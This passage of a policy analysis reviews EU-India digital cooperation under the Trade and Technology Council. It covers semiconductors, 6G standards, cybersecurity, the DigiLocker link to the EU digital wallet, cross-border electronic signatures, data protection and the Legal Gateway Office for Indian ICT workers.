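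India is also investing heavily in chips on its own. In July its cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a second chip programme worth about $13.25 billion, according to The Pioneer's *India key EU chip partner* (2026). It will fund design, equipment, materials, research and more factories. After the September conference, *India roundup* (Hsiao, 2026) described India's chip effort as moving from policy to production. The TTC has announced no chip budget.

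Companies can sign supply deals without the working group, but they cannot arrange for governments to share warnings or open publicly funded pilot lines. Murali Nair argued in *EU-India Cooperation*, an October 2026 article for the website Indo-Pacific Nexus, that new factories alone do not secure a supply chain, because a shortage of chemicals, gases, equipment or skilled workers can also stop production. He wanted the TTC to make chip supply security a core part of its work, starting with a joint map of where each side depends on others. Such a map would also identify dependencies for an early-warning system to monitor.

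### 6G: standards before networks

The telecoms industry expects to launch 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, around 2030. Companies settle the standards years earlier because phones, chips and base stations from different makers must work together from the first day. Chip makers need a stable specification before they can design a modem, and operators cannot cheaply change a network once they have built it. Much of the work takes place in 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies in which companies propose technical solutions and negotiate over which to adopt. Companies whose proposals are adopted gain a head start and often patent income, since competitors need licences for any patented technology that the standard requires.

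An Indian standards body developed a variant of 5G called 5Gi to improve rural coverage. Indian operators worried about the cost of separate equipment, and 5Gi's backers eventually merged it into the global standard. With 6G, India has a chance to propose its requirements earlier.

At the February 2025 meeting, ministers welcomed an MoU between the Bharat 6G Alliance and the EU's 6G Smart Networks and Services Industry Association. The Indian alliance is a government-backed group of companies, universities and research institutes. The European association represents industry and researchers in the EU's public-private 6G research programme. Because the MoU is between the two associations, it does not bind the Commission or the Indian government. According to the joint statement, it aims to align research priorities and create trusted telecoms networks and resilient supply chains. Leaving this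 work to the associations is sensible, since companies and institutes of the kind that belong to them do the research and write the proposals for standards.

Joint work under the MoU is hard to trace in official texts. In January 2026 leaders cited the MoU as one way to develop secure telecoms, but named no project. In July Virkkunen promised "closer alignment on global interoperable standards, including 6G", but neither her remarks nor the Commission's announcement mentioned the MoU. The official wording on standards has barely changed since May 2023, when ministers agreed to cooperate more on telecoms standardisation and to promote interoperable standards. In 2025 they repeated the promise almost word for word, adding "global". A joint trial, or a technical proposal to 3GPP with both European and Indian sponsors, would be better evidence of progress.

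### Cybersecurity, mostly handled elsewhere

The working group's promises of "trusted" telecoms are the closest it has come to a cybersecurity policy. Governments often use the word when they want to keep suppliers they consider risky, especially Chinese ones, out of their networks. Since 2021 India has required telecoms operators to connect new equipment only if it comes from government-approved sources. The EU has recommended since 2020 that its member states restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of 5G networks. The two sides therefore have similar policies to compare, though they named no supplier or country in their February 2025 statement.

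The public record contains little else on cybersecurity. The 2023 terms of reference list it as a possible subject. In February 2025 ministers committed to promoting connectivity "in a cyber-secure digital ecosystem", the only reference to the subject in their statement. An official mentioned cybersecurity frameworks in connection with the October 2025 meeting, and companies discussed cybersecurity at the Tech Business Forum in June 2026. It is absent from both the Commission's announcement of the July 2026 meeting and Virkkunen's remarks.

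The EU and India also address cybersecurity through other channels. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists a separate cyber dialogue, and the Security and Defence Partnership that the two sides signed at their January 2026 summit covers cyber threats and "hybrid" threats, which combine methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. At the summit they also launched negotiations on an agreement to exchange classified information, which could let officials share more detail about attacks.

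The leaders' agenda divides oversight in the same way. The TTC reviews progress on technology, while a separate ministerial Strategic Dialogue reviews security and defence, including cyber threats. Most cyber work therefore probably takes place through the security channels, although the existence of a dialogue does not prove that it has achieved much.

This arrangement is better suited to dealing with attacks by foreign states than to securing ordinary products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for connected devices and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, and India runs its own security tests for telecoms equipment. Exporters could save time and money if each side accepted some of the other's test results. Working Group 1 would be a natural place to negotiate this because its mandate includes standards and certification, but neither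 the 2025 joint statement nor the Commission's July 2026 announcement includes such a plan for cybersecurity.

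## Digital public infrastructure, electronic signatures and digital skills

Working Group 1's work on digital public infrastructure (DPI) has led to one signed document, a January 2026 arrangement on electronic signatures and seals. The arrangement is meant to make it easier to check in Europe whether a document signed in India is genuine, and vice versa. In July 2026 ministers agreed to explore a pilot linking India's DigiLocker with the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which would be a more ambitious step.

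### DigiLocker and the EU wallet

DigiLocker is an online service that people in India use to get and share official documents, such as driving licences, school certificates and degrees. MeitY launched it in 2015, and it has more than 500 million registered users. When a user requests a document, DigiLocker fetches it from the records of the issuing body, such as a university or transport department. Since 2017, these documents have had the same status under Indian rules as paper originals. Users can also upload scans of their own papers, but these do not have that status.

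The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a set of national phone apps built to common standards, so that a wallet from one country works in the others. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer at least one free of charge, but nobody has to use it. Holders will be able to prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of a document.

Member states have until late December 2026 to provide their wallets, so the EU-wide system was still incomplete on 5 December. Italy began adding documents to its public-services app in 2024, while Germany planned to open its wallet on 2 January 2027. Banks, telecoms operators and some other private companies have another year before they must accept the wallets. A pilot would connect an Indian service that has run for more than a decade to European wallets that are still being introduced.

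In India, the university or department that issues a document is responsible for its contents and signs it electronically. The signing certificate comes from a company licensed by the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA), a regulator under MeitY.

In the EU, member states vouch for the basic identity data in a digital wallet. Other credentials can come from public bodies or from "trust service providers", which issue electronic certificates and similar proofs. To gain "qualified" status, a provider must pass an audit, after which a national supervisor adds it to the country's trusted list. The European Commission publishes an index of these national lists, according to its *eSignature FAQ*.

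### From interoperability to a possible pilot

In May 2023 ministers agreed to make their digital public infrastructure (DPI) more interoperable and "on this basis" to promote secure, privacy-preserving systems to developing countries, according to the joint statement quoted in Bharat Express' *India, EU to coordinate policies concerning semiconductor sector* (2023). In February 2025 they added that the connected systems would have to respect human rights and protect personal data, privacy and intellectual property. They also again promised to promote such systems jointly, this time to "third countries" and without making this depend on interoperability, according to the text that the EEAS published.

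India has since promoted its systems widely, apparently without the EU. By July 2026 it had signed memorandums on sharing digital systems with 24 countries, agreed terms with Kenya for introducing DigiLocker, and begun building a basic version for Cuba. IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026), which reports a minister's statement to parliament, mentions no European role.

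The Tribune reported that the July 2026 joint statement mentions "a possible pilot" between DigiLocker and the EU wallet. The European Commission's own announcement refers to technical work on "digital wallets" but does not mention DigiLocker or a pilot, and it gives no budget, start date or participants.

DPI also seems to have missed out on another source of support. The EEAS's *EU INDIA Factsheet 2026* (2026) describes plans for joint innovation hubs and a start-up partnership covering AI, semiconductors, DPI and digital skills. But in July, ministers devoted both the first hub and the partnership to clean technologies.

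### The legal effect of the signature arrangement

The Secretary of MeitY and the Director-General of DG CNECT signed the Administrative Arrangement on Advanced Electronic Signatures and Seals on 27 January 2026, the day of the EU–India summit. A signature identifies a person, and a seal identifies an organisation. The text of the arrangement does not appear to be public, and an official notice, Digital India's *MeitY signs Administrative Arrangement on Advanced Electronic Signatures and Seals* (2026), is one sentence long.

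The fullest account is SMEStreet's *MeitY DG CONNECT Agreement For Cross Border E Signatures* (2026), which appears to reproduce MeitY's press release. The two sides "intend to link" their lists of recognised providers, so that software on one side can validate signatures from the other. MeitY expects this to let Indian exporters and European buyers sign contracts and invoices without paper or couriers. The CCA will carry out the Indian part under existing Indian law.

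The word "advanced" in the title limits what the arrangement can do. EU law has three levels of electronic signature:

- A simple signature can be as little as a name typed under an email.
- An advanced signature identifies the signer, stays under the signer's control and reveals any later change to the document.
- A qualified signature also needs a certificate from a qualified provider and an approved signing device. Only this level automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU.

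Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, a service from outside the EU could gain qualified status only through a formal agreement between the EU and the country concerned. The 2024 law also allows the Commission to grant this status through a legal act. An arrangement between a Commission department and an Indian ministry does not meet either requirement.

European courts already could not reject an electronic signature merely because it was electronic or below the qualified level, so the arrangement seems to change little in law. Its value is practical, because a signature that nobody can check is weak evidence whatever its legal status. In India, the CCA can formally recognise foreign certificate providers with the government's approval, but SMEStreet's account mentions no such decision.

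India's regulator, the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA), has published a template with stronger wording, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition of Electronic Signatures and Public Key Infrastructure*. Under it, each country would give the other's electronic signatures the same legal effect as traditional ones. India has also signed a preparatory agreement before. In 2014 the CCA and South Korea's internet security agency agreed to cooperate towards mutual recognition, according to an official answer in the Parliament of India.

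Ukraine is probably the best guide to what happens next. It passed a law modelled on the EU's rules in 2017, ran a pilot with Estonia and Lithuania in 2019 and by 2023 was the first non-EU country on the EU's list for advanced signatures, according to slides from a European Commission forum. Ukraine also had to amend its law and create a new trusted list for international use. Even then, the EU recognised its signatures only at the advanced level, the Estonian e-Governance Academy reported.

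According to other European Commission slides, the software for such lists converts each foreign provider's status into the nearest EU term, so that "granted" abroad becomes "recognised at national level". It then checks the signature as usual and adds a message that the signature is not qualified in the EU. India could use the same method, but it is unclear whether its list has been connected. In July ministers agreed to "continue technical work", which suggests that it was unfinished.

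### An illustration: a degree certificate from Jaipur

Suppose Meera, an engineering graduate from Jaipur, applies for a job at a software company in Eindhoven and sends her degree certificate from DigiLocker. The arrangement helps with the first two steps below but does not settle the other three.

1. Format: Meera sends a signed PDF. India has adopted more than 50 European standards on electronic signatures, including the one for PDFs, according to IoT Global Network's *ETSI-India cooperation bridging Europe and India through standardisation* (2025). The company's software can therefore probably read the signature. Putting the degree into an EU wallet is harder, because wallets hold structured credentials and not ordinary PDFs. Someone would have to convert or reissue it, and the arrangement is not known to cover that.
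2. Signature check: The software tests whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed, and whether the certificate was valid. It then looks for an authority that it trusts. Without a link to India's list it may report an unknown signer even if the degree is genuine. This is the problem that the arrangement addresses, once the lists are connected.
3. Trust in the issuer: A valid signature proves who signed the file, but not that the signer may award engineering degrees. Trusted lists cover certificate providers and do not accredit universities. The company still has to check the university and judge what the degree is worth in the Netherlands.
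4. Legal acceptance: A private employer can usually accept whatever proof it likes. A visa office or the regulator of a licensed profession may insist on formal recognition of the degree. India's rule that DigiLocker documents equal paper originals does not bind either of them.
5. Data protection: The company must follow EU privacy law when it stores Meera's certificate, and should collect only what it needs. If it contacts DigiLocker to confirm the degree, it may also send personal data to India.

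Meera would probably not have an EU wallet while living in India, since member states issue them to people they can identify. A pilot could let her send a credential straight from DigiLocker or load it into a wallet after moving. Sending it directly would be more useful for job applications, while using a wallet might suit someone dealing with a European university or public office after arrival.

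### Privacy law and the case for a narrow pilot

The main legal obstacle is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data can leave the EU freely only for countries that the European Commission has found to offer comparable protection. For other countries, the sender must use safeguards, such as standard contract terms, or a narrow exception. The Commission has made no such finding for India. Its *Daily News* reports that the EU and Brazil adopted their findings together, so that companies, public authorities and researchers can exchange data freely.

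India would face hard questions if it sought the same status. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and the government appoints the members of the board that enforces the act. The rules needed to apply the act came out only in November 2025 and gave organisations up to 18 months to comply. The act is less strict about data leaving India, which it allows unless the government has restricted transfers to the country concerned.

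A small pilot could avoid most of this. It might cover one type of document, a few universities and a few employers, with volunteers who send their own certificates. Employers could check for cancelled certificates by downloading the complete list, so DigiLocker would have no record of which company was checking whose degree. Almost no personal data would then need to be transferred from the EU to India.

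This case is convincing for a pilot with degree certificates, where most of the data travels from India to Europe, but weaker for a permanent link. A larger system would include people who share data because an employer or a public office expects it, and EU regulators are wary of relying on consent then. European credentials stored by Indian companies would also raise the question of who protects them there. The EU and India might therefore still have to settle the transfer problem before expanding a successful pilot.

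### Data governance and the UN commitments

The working group has done little publicly on data governance outside DPI. In 2023 ministers saw "an opportunity" to work together on it, as well as on online platforms and telecoms regulation. The 2025 statement has no separate item on data governance.

Companies have been more specific. At the June 2026 business forum, a panel asked for guidance under the TTC to help small firms, which lack the lawyers and technical staff of large companies, comply with both the GDPR and the Indian act. According to the EU-India TTC Business Forum's summary, *Cybersecurity and Data Governance* (2026), A.K. Tiwari of the Indian telecoms operator Reliance Jio argued that the two laws already give users broadly similar rights. Joint guidance would be a modest and useful first product, and neither side would have to change its law.

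In February 2025, ministers also agreed to work together on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted by consensus in September 2024. The compact is a set of shared aims on internet access, data, AI and online safety, and it encourages countries to build DPI. The ministers did not name a joint project to implement it.

Their other UN commitment concerned the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The EU and India wanted the review to maintain support for the "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society help governments run the internet. India's backing is notable because in 2011 it proposed a UN committee of governments to oversee internet policy.

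The UN General Assembly finished the review in December 2025. It reaffirmed the model and made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all these groups. Ministers got the outcome they wanted, but many other governments wanted it too, and there is no public evidence that EU–Indian coordination made a difference. The Commission mentioned neither the compact nor the review in its July 2026 announcement.

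### Digital skills and the Legal Gateway Office

In both 2023 and 2025, ministers promised to narrow the digital skills gap, encourage exchanges of talent and "explore" mutual recognition of certifications. Of these, recognition would help someone like Meera most, because employers and authorities could rely on an agreed understanding of her qualification. No agreed list of certifications appears to have followed.

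The EU has moved faster on helping workers find jobs. Henna Virkkunen and Subrahmanyam Jaishankar opened the European Legal Gateway Office in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Launch European Legal Gateway Office India* (2026). It is the first pilot of its kind and serves Indian workers, students and researchers in information and communications technology (ICT). It has an office in India, a support office in the EU and an online tool.

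The office's planned services include job fairs and step-by-step guidance on visas, residence permits and the recognition of skills. It will also help European employers find Indian candidates and learn which skills are available (European Commission, *Henna Virkkunen and India’s Minister of External Affairs Dr. S Jaishankar*, 2026). The Commission hopes to extend the office beyond ICT later.

The pilot does not give Indian applicants a new right to work in the EU. Member states still decide on visas and permits, each with its own procedures, so a single place for advice could be useful. A separate memorandum on mobility, listed in the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *List of Outcomes* from the January summit, provides a wider framework for cooperation on migration.

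In July ministers promised further support for the mobility of ICT professionals. The Commission's announcement gives no figures for how many people the office had advised or how many had found jobs or university places through it. Visitor numbers would show whether the office is known, but its effect on hiring will be harder to measure because many Indian ICT workers already moved to Europe without it.
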